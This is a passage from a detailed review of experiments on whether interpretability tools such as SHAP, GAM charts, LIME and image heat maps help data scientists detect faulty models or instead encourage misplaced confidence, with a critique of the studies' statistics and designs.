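The bottom row is the most damaging result. Participants in that row often thought the score was the model's prediction or the recorded outcome for each person (whether they earned more than $50,000). Someone who makes the second mistake will read the age curve as a chart of who earns more. The spike at 38 then looks like a fact about 38-year-olds and gives no reason to suspect the data.

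The third row is harder to judge because a person who writes "SHAP value" when asked what the SHAP value axis shows may know nothing more, or may be tired of a long survey. Kaur and colleagues concede that they had difficulty separating a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. The number of accurate answers is therefore a minimum for how many people knew what the axis meant, and the bottom row is reasonable evidence that about half did not.

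The 1.9 per cent also can't be a share of 197 people, because three people would be 1.5 per cent and four would be 2.0. It must be a share of a smaller number of answers, which the paper doesn't give, so it represents one, two or three people.

The multiple-choice questions were much easier, because the right answer was whatever the chart showed. One asked for the third most important feature "according to the explanation system", which a reader can answer by counting down three bars without knowing what their length measures. Scrambling the plots didn't make these questions harder, and participants did no worse on them.

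Confidence in one's reading tracked accuracy on these questions, with a correlation of 0.49, which suggests that data scientists have some idea how well they read charts. The squared correlation is 0.24, so differences in accuracy account for about a quarter of the variation in confidence. The correlation doesn't show whether the level of confidence was right, since it would be the same if everyone had rated themselves two points higher. It also concerns the easy questions, and a person could be rightly sure of having found the third bar while being wrong about what the bar meant.

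Despite this weak understanding, participants expected a lot of the tools. Some listed uses that no interpretability tool could support at the time, such as automatically checking the data for societal bias.

### GAM charts were easier to read

On both genuine and scrambled charts, people using the GAM answered more questions correctly, felt surer of their reading and found the task less demanding than people using SHAP. Kaur and colleagues conclude that GAM explanations are easier to understand than SHAP explanations. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two packages, but they differ in several ways. The SHAP charts described a different model, LightGBM, because computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long, and the two tools draw their charts differently. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the mathematics and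 how much from the drawing.

The GAM's advantage may also vary with the dataset. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines how features of a GAM's curve, such as its number of peaks and dips, relate to the mental effort of reading it. The advantage might be smaller for a GAM with jagged curves.

Participants with scrambled GAM charts were less confident in the model than those with scrambled SHAP charts, which Kaur and colleagues count as an argument for GAMs. If GAM charts are easier to read, it makes sense that more people noticed when the scrambled ones looked wrong. But their lower confidence had no detectable effect on deployment ratings.

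### What scrambling changed

With both tools, people were less confident in the model when the charts were scrambled. Kaur and colleagues rightly call this reassuring, because it shows that the content of the charts mattered and that seeing a chart was not enough. It is probably the most important result against the view that data scientists look at these plots without taking anything in.

The paper reports the overall effect as F(1,101) = 25.05. The second number in the brackets depends on how many people the test included. With 197 people in four groups it should be 193, but 101 implies about 105 people. The other tests in the paper match the full sample, and no pair of the four groups adds up to 105. The 101 may be a misprint, or the researchers may have run this test on a smaller set of responses. The 1.9 per cent figure in the axis descriptions slightly supports the second explanation,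 because it equals two people out of 105, but that may be a coincidence.

The effect is highly significant whether the test included 197 people or 105, but its size depends on which number is right. By a rough conversion, the gap between genuine and scrambled charts is about 0.7 standard deviations with 197 people and nearly 1.0 with 105, a substantial drop in either case. If the test left out half the sample, we would need to know why before fully trusting the result.

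Confidence in the explanations didn't fall, which seems odd because the researchers had changed only the explanations. One possible reason is the ambiguity of "reasonable" described earlier. A participant who took it to mean "faithful to the model" could believe a chart with native country at the top and decide that the model was poor, when the fault was in the chart. Participants who couldn't run code could detect this only by noticing that the chart didn't match the curves.

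Few participants in any group expressed suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. The written answers probably undercount doubt, because the rating scale asked everyone for a judgement, while participants could have suspicions without writing them down. The answers still suggest that the charts are a poor way to catch faults, because colleagues have nothing to investigate if a data scientist feels vaguely less confident but doesn't say why.

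### Most people would deploy the model anyway

On average, participants were not very confident that the model was reasonable. Yet of the 197 participants, only 36 (18.3 per cent) gave it a low deployment rating and 28 (14.2 per cent) were neutral. The other 133, about two-thirds, rated it above the middle of the scale.

Most people who gave high ratings relied on intuition from past work, which helps to explain the mismatch. One participant with genuine SHAP charts thought the performance figures looked good and would "deploy it and see if it works". This person may have had doubts and seen deployment as the way to settle them. Some who gave high ratings said they would persuade a customer simply by asking the customer to trust their judgement.

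Others did use the charts, but mainly to build a story. A participant with scrambled SHAP charts explained that a married, white, college-educated person working full-time in the private sector would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, with genuine SHAP charts, decided that the model's higher score for widowed people was correct because they were more likely to inherit. People can tell a story like this about almost any arrangement of census features, so being able to tell one does not test the model.

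The participants who gave low or neutral ratings used the charts more as the charts' designers intended. One asked whether using a model whose strongest predictor was marital status would mean approving loans for married people and refusing them to single people. But some of the caution had nothing to do with what the charts showed. One participant who saw genuine GAM charts complained of "no overall test score" and called the model far from deployment.

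Many participants, then, based their decisions on things that scrambling could not affect, such as performance figures or habit, which may be why deployment ratings did not differ between genuine and scrambled charts. The experiment could also have missed a small difference. Assuming that deployment ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the averages for everyone with scrambled charts and everyone with genuine charts would have to differ by about 0.4 points for a standard test to detect it. The scrambled charts did not cause a large fall in willingness to deploy, although they gave people good reason to be much less willing.

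### Who gave the high ratings

Kaur and colleagues also used a regression to look for the characteristics that went with high deployment ratings. A regression estimates how much the rating changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. Four of the 12 characteristics had a statistically significant association:

$$\text{rating} = \text{constant} + 0.37\,E + 0.23\,M - 0.02\,T - 0.01\,A + \dots$$

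$E$ is confidence that the explanations were reasonable, $M$ is confidence that the model was reasonable, $T$ is time spent using machine learning, and $A$ is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The dots stand for the other eight characteristics. All 12 together account for about 37 per cent of the variation in ratings.

The equation predicts that a participant who rates the explanations at 6 will rate the model 0.74 points higher for deployment than an otherwise identical participant who rates them at 4. The paper doesn't state the units for experience and accuracy, but their small coefficients suggest months and percentage points. If so, four more years of experience would lower the predicted rating by about one point, and answering all four questions correctly instead of two would lower it by about half a point. So people who read the charts better were more reluctant to deploy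 the model, which is what one would hope for with a model trained on corrupted data.

These are associations, and the researchers had not preregistered them. Some people give generous ratings to everything, which alone would make $E$ and $M$ rise with the deployment rating. The equation therefore doesn't show that persuading someone that an explanation is reasonable makes them more willing to deploy. It is consistent with the scrambling result, because even if scrambled charts lowered confidence in the model by a full point, the equation would predict a fall of only 0.23 points in the deployment rating, which the experiment would probably not have detected.

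Experience was only weakly correlated with both kinds of confidence, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, though the paper also describes it as "strongly negatively correlated" with them. It accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7 per cent in confidence in the model. The paper gives the −0.17 correlation a p-value below 0.01, but with 197 people it reaches that level only in a one-sided test. More experienced data scientists were somewhat more sceptical on average, but there was a great deal of overlap. For example, a participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no red flags in scrambled GAM charts.

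Later studies cast doubt on whether experience protects against unwarranted confidence. In the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues, experts did no better than novices on questions about SHAP charts, and were just as confident. For *Explain it Like I'm Me* (2025), Khadar, Timma and colleagues recruited 149 people online who had passed a short machine-learning quiz. The participants guessed the incomes of eight people from the same census data, first alone and then with a model and SHAP charts. In simple statistical models, experience, personality and demographics had little effect on how participants used the help. The participants were not necessarily data scientists, so this is weaker evidence about practitioners. Khadar and colleagues also count the 2020 survey among the studies in which knowledge of AI did not help, although experience was associated with better reading and more caution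 in that survey's regressions.

### No group worked without plots

All 197 participants had plots and a faulty model, like the people in the observed sessions, so they belong in group D of the ideal experiment. No group rated the same model from its performance figures alone, so the two-thirds who gave it high deployment ratings might have rated it as high or higher without seeing any plots. Several of the reasons they gave suggest that at least some of them would have.

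The experiment is better suited to testing whether a chart's content affects confidence or its presence is enough. Content clearly affected confidence in the model, but the experiment found no sign that it affected willingness to deploy. The deployment result supports the claim that participants were inattentive when making that decision, and the axis descriptions support the claim that many misread the plots, but neither shows that plots raised anyone's confidence.

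The abstract on Kaur and colleagues' project page nevertheless says that "data scientists over-trust and misuse interpretability tools", and later accounts make stronger claims. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), describing what appears to be this survey, reports that a large proportion of data scientists over-trust explanations, especially from widely used tools. The survey did not count how many people over-trusted explanations, and the remarks about popular tools came from the 11 observed sessions. In the introduction to the thesis at ING, Baghele writes of a positive correlation between a tool's popularity and participants' confidence in it, but Kaur and colleagues did not calculate one.

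As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the scrambled-plot experiment, and Baghele's study at ING did not include it. The closest follow-up is *Interpretability Gone Bad*, in which Kaur and colleagues added a group without tools, which the 2020 design lacked.

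## An experiment with and without interpretability tools

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave one group no interpretability tool. That group is close to group C of the ideal experiment, in which people judge a faulty model without plots.

All participants analysed the same census data, which had two faults. The researchers again changed the age to 38 for 10 per cent of the people earning over $50,000, and kept both copies of the education feature. Participants explored the data in a notebook where they could run code, and answered questions in a separate online survey. Every notebook described the data and reported the model's accuracy on training and test data.

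One group saw static charts of a GAM (24 people), and another saw static charts of SHAP values for a LightGBM model (25). Two others used interactive dashboards. Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (22 people) displayed the GAM and let users filter the data, click on a feature to see its curve, and look for small changes that would reverse a prediction. Google's What-If Tool (23 people) displayed the LightGBM model with SHAP values and let users edit a person's details and see the new prediction. The remaining 25 people got a model built with XGBoost, another tree-based package, and had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted.

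Participants had practised machine learning for 40 months on average. Only 35 called themselves data scientists, and the rest included researchers, engineers and software developers.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Kaur and colleagues wanted to test a theory about why people misuse interpretability tools. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and mental capacity to weigh every option, so they choose sensibly within those limits. This is called bounded rationality. One form of it is satisficing, which means accepting an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Most people do this when they order food from an app, picking something popular without comparing every dish.

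Satisficing can lead to right or wrong answers, depending on the shortcut. The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and the question is which change would reverse that prediction. Raising the age to 70 sounds reasonable, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it doesn't reverse the prediction for someone in first class. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 does reverse it. Because both answers sound reasonable, a data scientist has to check them to know which is right.

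The researchers wrote five multiple-choice questions to detect such shortcuts. The questions covered which feature to drop, at which ages a high income was most likely, what the model predicted for one person, why it was wrong about another, and which change would reverse a prediction.

The question about one person's prediction included a local explanation with the prediction cropped out. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the published answer options.

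| Part of the model | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Intercept (the model's constant) | −1.5 |
| Never married | −0.6 |
| Education | +1.1 |
| Hours per week | +0.7 |
| Occupation | +0.5 |
| Age | +0.3 |

The contributions sum to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62, so the model predicts an income above $50,000. Participants chose from five answers, which are slightly shortened here.

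| Answer | How the researchers classified it |
|---|---|
| Above $50,000, because the positive influences outweigh the negative ones | Accurate |
| Above $50,000, because this person's values have a positive influence in the dependence plots | Plausible and accurate |
| $50,000 or less, because the intercept is strongly negative | Visually plausible but wrong |
| $50,000 or less, because the person never married | Plausible from common beliefs, but wrong |
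| $50,000 or less, because the negative influences outweigh the positive ones | Inaccurate |

The longest bar on this chart is the intercept, and it points towards a low income. Someone who looks only at that bar will pick the third answer, but adding up six numbers leads to the first. The categories are an imperfect guide to how people reasoned, because a careful person who used the right method could choose the last answer after an arithmetic mistake.

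All five questions had this mix of options. Two of the five options counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40 per cent on average.

### Fewer correct answers, in less time

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Plausible but wrong | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% |
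| Inaccurate | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Average time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, practitioners with interpretability tools were "17% less accurate". This is a gap in percentage points, between 59.2 per cent without tools and about 42 per cent with them, and it amounts to a relative drop of 29 per cent. On average, people answered about three of the five questions correctly without tools and about two with them. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be between 8 and 25 points.

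Practitioners in the tool groups scored 42 per cent, hardly better than the 40 per cent expected from guessing without seeing the data. The two figures are too close to tell apart in this experiment. The groups' choices were not entirely random, because they picked the plainly accurate option somewhat more often than chance would predict and the inaccurate one somewhat less often.

This also weakens the evidence for satisficing. Kaur and colleagues count three of the five options as plausible, and people with tools chose one of those three 60 per cent of the time, exactly the rate expected from guessing. The no-tool group did so only 39 per cent of the time. Perhaps the charts drew people to answers that looked right, or perhaps some people with tools barely tried. Kaur and colleagues report that the visually obvious option accounted for most of the plausible wrong answers, which supports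 the first explanation.

Satisficing does not seem to explain the whole gap in accuracy. It should lead mostly to plausible mistakes, but plausible wrong answers account for only about 7 of the 17 points, and inaccurate ones for the other 10. The paper overstates how strongly the type of answer depended on the group. It reports an effect size of 0.47, which it calls large, but this figure comes from dividing by the number of people instead of the 595 answers counted in the table. The correct value is about 0.21.

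The difference in time is striking, but it is unclear whether the times are totals or averages per question. The paper defines them as how long participants took "to answer all five MCQs on average". Totals seem more likely, since 19.7 minutes per question would mean more than an hour and a half on five questions for a $25 gift card. If they are totals, people with tools averaged less than a minute per question.

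### What happened to confidence

After the questions, participants rated from 0 to 7 how confident they were in their answers and how confident they were that their setup's data and outputs were free of errors. On the same scale, they rated whether a bank could use the dataset for loan decisions in 2022, how ready the model was for deployment, and whether accuracy was a suitable measure of performance. The researchers averaged these last three ratings into one rating of hypothetical use.

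In the comparison between groups C and D, the no-tool group was more cautious about its own answers, the setup and hypothetical use. This is the direction that critics of the plots would predict. The data contained errors, so people who were more confident that it had none were more mistaken.

The result is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy. Kaur and colleagues planned formal tests for accuracy, time and effort, but they only describe the differences in confidence between the groups. The rating of hypothetical use also combines willingness to deploy, the decision that matters most, with two other judgements.

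The no-tool group may have been cautious because the work was hard, not because they understood the model better. They had spent longer on the task and had written or debugged code, and a difficult task can make anyone less sure of the result. Only a comparison with a sound model could settle this, and the trial did not include one, so groups A and B of the ideal experiment remained empty.

Across all participants, accuracy went with doubt:

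| Rating | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own answers | −0.25 |
| Confidence in the setup | −0.28 |
| Hypothetical use of the data and model | −0.28 |
| Belief that the data contained errors | +0.30 |

Each of these modest correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues present them only as a source of hypotheses. The correlations also combine all five groups. The no-tool group was both the most accurate and the most cautious, which would produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group. This is unlikely to fully explain the −0.25 correlation, because differences between groups would have to account for about half of the variation in confidence.

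A negative correlation does not necessarily contradict the 2020 survey, in which Kaur and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their reading of the charts answered more questions correctly. The 2020 questions were only about what the chart showed. The 2024 questions were about the data and the model, and the researchers had deliberately made one of the obvious answers wrong, so a confident reader of the charts could easily choose it. The 2024 participants also rated their confidence in their answers rather than in their reading of a chart, and some of them had no chart to read.

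### Why the dashboards did not help

Kaur and colleagues predicted that dashboard users would take longer, use less effort and give more accurate answers than the no-tool group, but none of these predictions held. They had expected the dashboards to do better than static charts because they thought people who can filter, click and edit would spend more time with a model and think more carefully about it.

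Dashboard users spent no more time than people with static charts, found the work harder and used more than twice as many hints. Their accuracy was about two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, but the dashboards are unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than about six points over static charts.

The participants' comments suggest why. One What-If Tool user found the notebook intuitive but called the dashboard, with its colours, words and toggles, "extremely burdensome to navigate". An Explanation Dashboard user complained that one small change took too many clicks. Others could not connect information across screens, and some gave up exploring and used the tool only to confirm what they already believed.

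Both kinds of tool therefore seem to have led people to take shortcuts, but for opposite reasons. People with static charts felt they understood everything quickly and saw no need to continue. Dashboard users found the tool tiring and wanted to finish, a pattern Kaur and colleagues call "surviving". They inferred these reasons from ratings and written comments, since they did not observe anyone at work.

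The result applies to two crowded, general-purpose dashboards that people used for a few minutes, most of them probably with little practice. People might do better with a simpler tool, or with the same tool after a month of use.

### Experience changed which mistakes people made

Experience with machine learning, interpretability tools or the particular setup did not predict whether people satisficed. An accurate understanding of what the tool could do, which the researchers measured with a separate question, did not predict this either.

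Experience made some difference to the kind of mistake people made. Those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools, and those who understood their tool better, were less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart most obviously suggested. The effect of experience was small, and it explained about 9 per cent of the variation in how often people chose those answers.

Avoiding the chart's obvious answer helps only if people replace it with something better, and some replaced it with their own assumptions. One participant with GAM charts described guessing which features mattered based on similar datasets they had seen. A What-If Tool user relied on common sense about age, occupation and working hours, and said it was possible to answer "even without looking at feature importance". Experts in the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues similarly started from their own ideas and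 skimmed the charts. These habits often give the right answer in a familiar dataset, but they don't help when the data contain an unexpected error.

The paper also reports that more usable tools led to more satisficing. The researchers treated low effort and few hints as signs of satisficing, but people ought to need less effort and fewer hints with a usable tool. Usability predicted those two measures but not accuracy, so the trial does not show that making a tool easier to use makes people's answers worse.

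### Did the charts cause the mistakes?

Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that something about the tool groups' conditions lowered their accuracy. But the charts were not the only difference between the groups.

One difference between the groups was the model they used. Kaur and colleagues say the LightGBM model's outputs matched those of the no-tool group's XGBoost model. The GAM differed more from XGBoost than LightGBM did, yet people with GAM charts scored about the same as people with SHAP charts of the LightGBM model. The choice of model therefore probably explains little of the gap.

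A more serious problem is that the no-tool group wrote code and read documentation far more than the others did, which may have taught them about the data. Kaur and colleagues take roughly the view that charts do harm by giving people a finished product that makes this work seem unnecessary. If so, the harm may come from skipping the work rather than from anything on the charts, and the same charts might do no harm to a data scientist who had already explored the data. The trial had no group that received charts and also had to write code, so it could not separate the two explanations.

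The no-tool group also had some explanations. To stop people from giving up, the researchers offered hints that included code for ranking the features, raw numbers for a dependence plot and a link to a package for local explanations. For the question about one person's prediction, the hint showed the local explanation. People in this group used three of the five hints on average, so many probably saw that chart or made their own. The trial is better described as comparing ready-made explanations with ones people had to work for. The hints alone can't account for the higher accuracy, because dashboard users took slightly more of them and did no better than people with static charts.

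The no-tool group took 19.7 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 17.3, so a few people must have taken very long. Perhaps they were working hard, or perhaps they left the survey open while doing something else. The researchers acknowledge that time spent exploring the data was particularly hard to record. The averages and standard deviations in their table also imply a test statistic of about 17.5 for time, but the paper reports 4.15. Either value would be statistically significant, and the other three statistics in the table agree with the figures beside them.

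Dropouts could also have distorted the comparison. The researchers expected the no-tool version to be the hardest. If less motivated people quit that version but clicked through to the end of the versions with charts, the remaining no-tool participants would have been more diligent from the start. The five groups ended up nearly equal in size, which is somewhat reassuring, but the paper doesn't report how many people started in each.

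The flat pay may have encouraged participants to rush. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so finishing faster raised their hourly rate. Kaur and colleagues accept that rewarding correct answers might have improved performance, but think the rewards would have to be substantial to influence professionals with full-time jobs. The incentive was the same in every group, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them. But it could have made the charts a more tempting shortcut than they would be at work, where a bad model can damage someone's reputation.

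The researchers recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and accepted people who rated their own experience at 2 or more out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues' later trouble with online recruits and the near-chance scores in this survey are both reasons to doubt how many of these people were practitioners. Participants are unlikely to have had a chatbot answer for them, though, because the survey took place in 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

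Two later studies avoid some of these problems. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares Shapley explanations with no explanation in the same screen layout, and measures the accuracy, confidence and speed of analysts who review individual cases. However, these analysts use a model's predictions rather than decide whether the model is fit to deploy.

The other study is closer to data scientists' work. In March 2025, Bauer and colleagues, in *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, registered a trial in which up to 200 professional developers would each build a model to predict apartment prices in German cities. All would write code in a notebook, and a random half would also have a function that drew SHAP charts. They would have ten days, with a prize for the best model in each group. The plan compares how well developers expect their models to perform with the models' actual performance,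 which directly tests whether their confidence is justified. The trial would recruit through an online labour market, so the doubts about recruitment remain.

Bauer and colleagues worried about the opposite danger from the one Kaur and colleagues studied. They argue that developers who see explanations may reject a good model because it conflicts with their beliefs. To test this, they planned to show half of the participants the features' real names and the other half masked names, which give no basis for prior beliefs. The registry entry lists no results.

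### When explanations make checking easier

The 2024 trial might suggest that ready-made explanations inevitably make people careless. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people instead decide, often without realising it, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

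$$(q - p)\,B > c$$

Here $p$ is the person's estimate of the chance that a quick answer is right, $q$ is the chance after checking, $B$ is the value of a right answer, and $c$ is the effort checking takes. Suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of effort, a quick answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and checking always gives the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. An explanation that cuts the checking time from five minutes to four doesn't make checking worthwhile, but one that cuts it to ten seconds does. Doubling the value of a right answer raises the limit to four minutes.

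Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

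The highlighted path did not change overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance on 50 by 50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone but still fairly easy when following a highlighted path. The researchers had expected a benefit on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the theory did not predict exactly where the effect would begin. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow than a written list of directions. It also fell when correct answers paid more.

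Kaur and colleagues cite these results as a sign that a different task or different pay might have changed their own findings. They add that people still need something to make them check, such as a reward, an enjoyable task or a design that forces them to think.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile when we compare how a reader finds an error in each. In the maze, a path through a wall is enough to show that the suggestion is wrong. A chart of the census model doesn't show an error this directly. It draws attention to the spike at age 38, but a reader who finds the spike suspicious still has to go back to the data and count, and the chart doesn't make that any easier.

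A chart may also raise $p$ by making people more confident in their quick answer. Suppose checking takes three minutes and a right answer is again worth ten. Someone who thinks their quick answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right expects to gain four minutes' worth by checking, so they check. If a chart that seems to confirm the answer raises their estimate to 90 per cent, the expected gain falls to one minute's worth, so they don't check. In this case, people miss the error because of misplaced confidence. Comments from the 2024 trial fit this explanation, since participants with static charts felt that the charts "cross-verified their own understanding". But neither study tested it, which would require measuring people's confidence before they decided whether to check.

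The maze results also come from an unusually favourable setting. Participants needed no expertise and practised beforehand with immediate feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes. Data scientists deciding whether to deploy a model rarely get that kind of practice with it.

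## Tests of whether explanations expose a faulty model

In the maze experiment, people could see at once that a suggestion was wrong if its path went through a wall. Explanations of image models can make errors almost as easy to see. They mark the parts of a photograph that influenced a prediction, and a reader can often see that the marked part is irrelevant. Several researchers have used these explanations to test whether technically trained people reject a model they should reject. Their results include the best evidence that interpretability tools can reduce misplaced confidence.

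### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test comes from the paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

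The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

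| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least seven students stopped trusting the classifier. If none moved the other way, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about one time in 64. The students could also say what was wrong, unlike most participants in the scrambled-plot experiment, who rarely put a suspicion into words. A colleague who hears that the classifier relies on snow knows to collect photographs of huskies in snow. However, 25 of the 27 students named the snow and 3 still trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

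The test was favourable to LIME in several ways. Snow is easy to see and name. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose the ten photographs, and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to the snow. A data scientist with thousands of test images has to decide which ones to look at. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current tests of explanations as debugging aids might not transfer to real-world scenarios.

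The study also had no comparison group. Some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the photographs twice, and repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. A later husky-and-wolf test in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) added a group without explanations and a group with uninformative ones, but its participants were online crowd workers. Because the students never judged a good classifier, we can't tell whether the explanations would have made them distrust that too.

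### A fault that LIME shows and one that it hides

LIME explains an image prediction by altering the image. It divides the photograph into patches, greys out different combinations of them, and records the model's output for each altered version. It then gives each patch a weight, choosing the weights that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered version of the photograph and $f(z)$ is the model's output for it. The explanation's estimate of that output is $g(z)$, the sum of a constant and the weights of the patches still visible. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes versions close to the original count more. The display highlights the patches with the largest weights.

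Two invented classifiers show what LIME can and can't reveal. One calls an animal a wolf if there is snow, and the other calls a photograph "retro" if it has a sepia tint. Ribeiro and colleagues give the second as an example of something LIME cannot explain. Each photograph has only two patches, and for simplicity all four versions count equally.

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" (animal, snow) | Probability of "retro" (chair, wall) |
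|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Animal or chair only | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Snow or wall only | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A patch's weight is the model's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output when the patch is grey. For the snow this is 0.875 − 0.175 = 0.70, and for the animal it is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. The display highlights the snow, making it plain that the model relies mainly on the background rather than the animal.

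In the retro photograph, either patch alone reveals the tint. The chair and the wall each get a weight of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The display therefore highlights them equally, although the model's prediction depends on neither object. If the chair is old, the explanation even looks sensible. Reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because LIME builds its explanation only from patches and the tint isn't a patch.

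Explanations based on words or columns of data have the same limit, because they help a reader spot a fault only if a feature looks out of place. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. The explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those messages were in the atheism group. A reader can catch this because the word has its own bar on the chart. A chart of a medical model would expose reliance on the patient's ID number in the same way. But readers expect to see marital status, so its bar would look ordinary despite the data-cleaning error described earlier.

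### Would you sell this dog classifier?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested more kinds of fault and included a sound model for comparison. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs alongside the predicted breeds and heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction. They rated whether the model was ready to sell from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

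The heat maps came from three methods. Gradient maps show how strongly the model's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these maps over many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's responses as a blank image gradually changes into the photograph.

The researchers planted four faults:

- a model that learned from photographs with a fixed background for each breed, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a highway for pugs;
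- a model that learned from randomly assigned breed labels;
- a model whose final layer contained random numbers;
- a sound model given breeds that it had never learned.

The background fault is the closest to the husky test. The average ratings depended heavily on the method behind the heat maps.

| Heat map | Sound model | Model with background fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
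| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People with SmoothGrad or Gradient maps rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one. People with Integrated Gradients maps rated it slightly higher, although the models were the same. This is surprising because the three methods did about equally well in a numerical check on a simpler model that told birds from dogs. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with one that marked only the misleading background. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.83 for SmoothGrad and Gradient and 0.85 for Integrated Gradients. So a map can contain evidence of a fault without people recognising it.

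Participants also gave a reason for each rating, either from a list or in their own words. For the background fault, most people shown each type of map said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. For the other three faults, participants relied overwhelmingly on the predicted breeds and rarely on the maps. They firmly rejected these models. The model with random labels, for example, received median ratings of 1 or 2.

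The abstract concludes that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions" (the heat maps). This seems too harsh for the background fault, where most people cited the map and two of the three methods produced a large gap in ratings. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned that the ratings for that fault varied widely and that some people still recommended the model. With the other faults, people could reject the model without a heat map because they could see that its labels were wrong, such as a beagle labelled as a pug. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a subject they know nothing about. That may be closer to a data scientist's position with a loan model, since nobody can tell by looking at an applicant whether the prediction is wrong.

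All the participants saw heat maps, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the models without them. An image of a pug on a highway might have made people suspicious even without a heat map.

### When nobody mentions the fault

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group that saw only predictions. They also warned participants in a random half of the conditions about possible spurious signals. These are things in a picture that go with the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task, such as the snow behind the wolves.

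The ratings come from both trained people and novices, since the 200 participants had more mixed backgrounds than the earlier group. Thirty were machine-learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. Another 50 described themselves as very familiar with the subject, 47 as having limited familiarity and 52 as having none.

The signals in the paper were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the class linked with the signal, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent for every signal and class.

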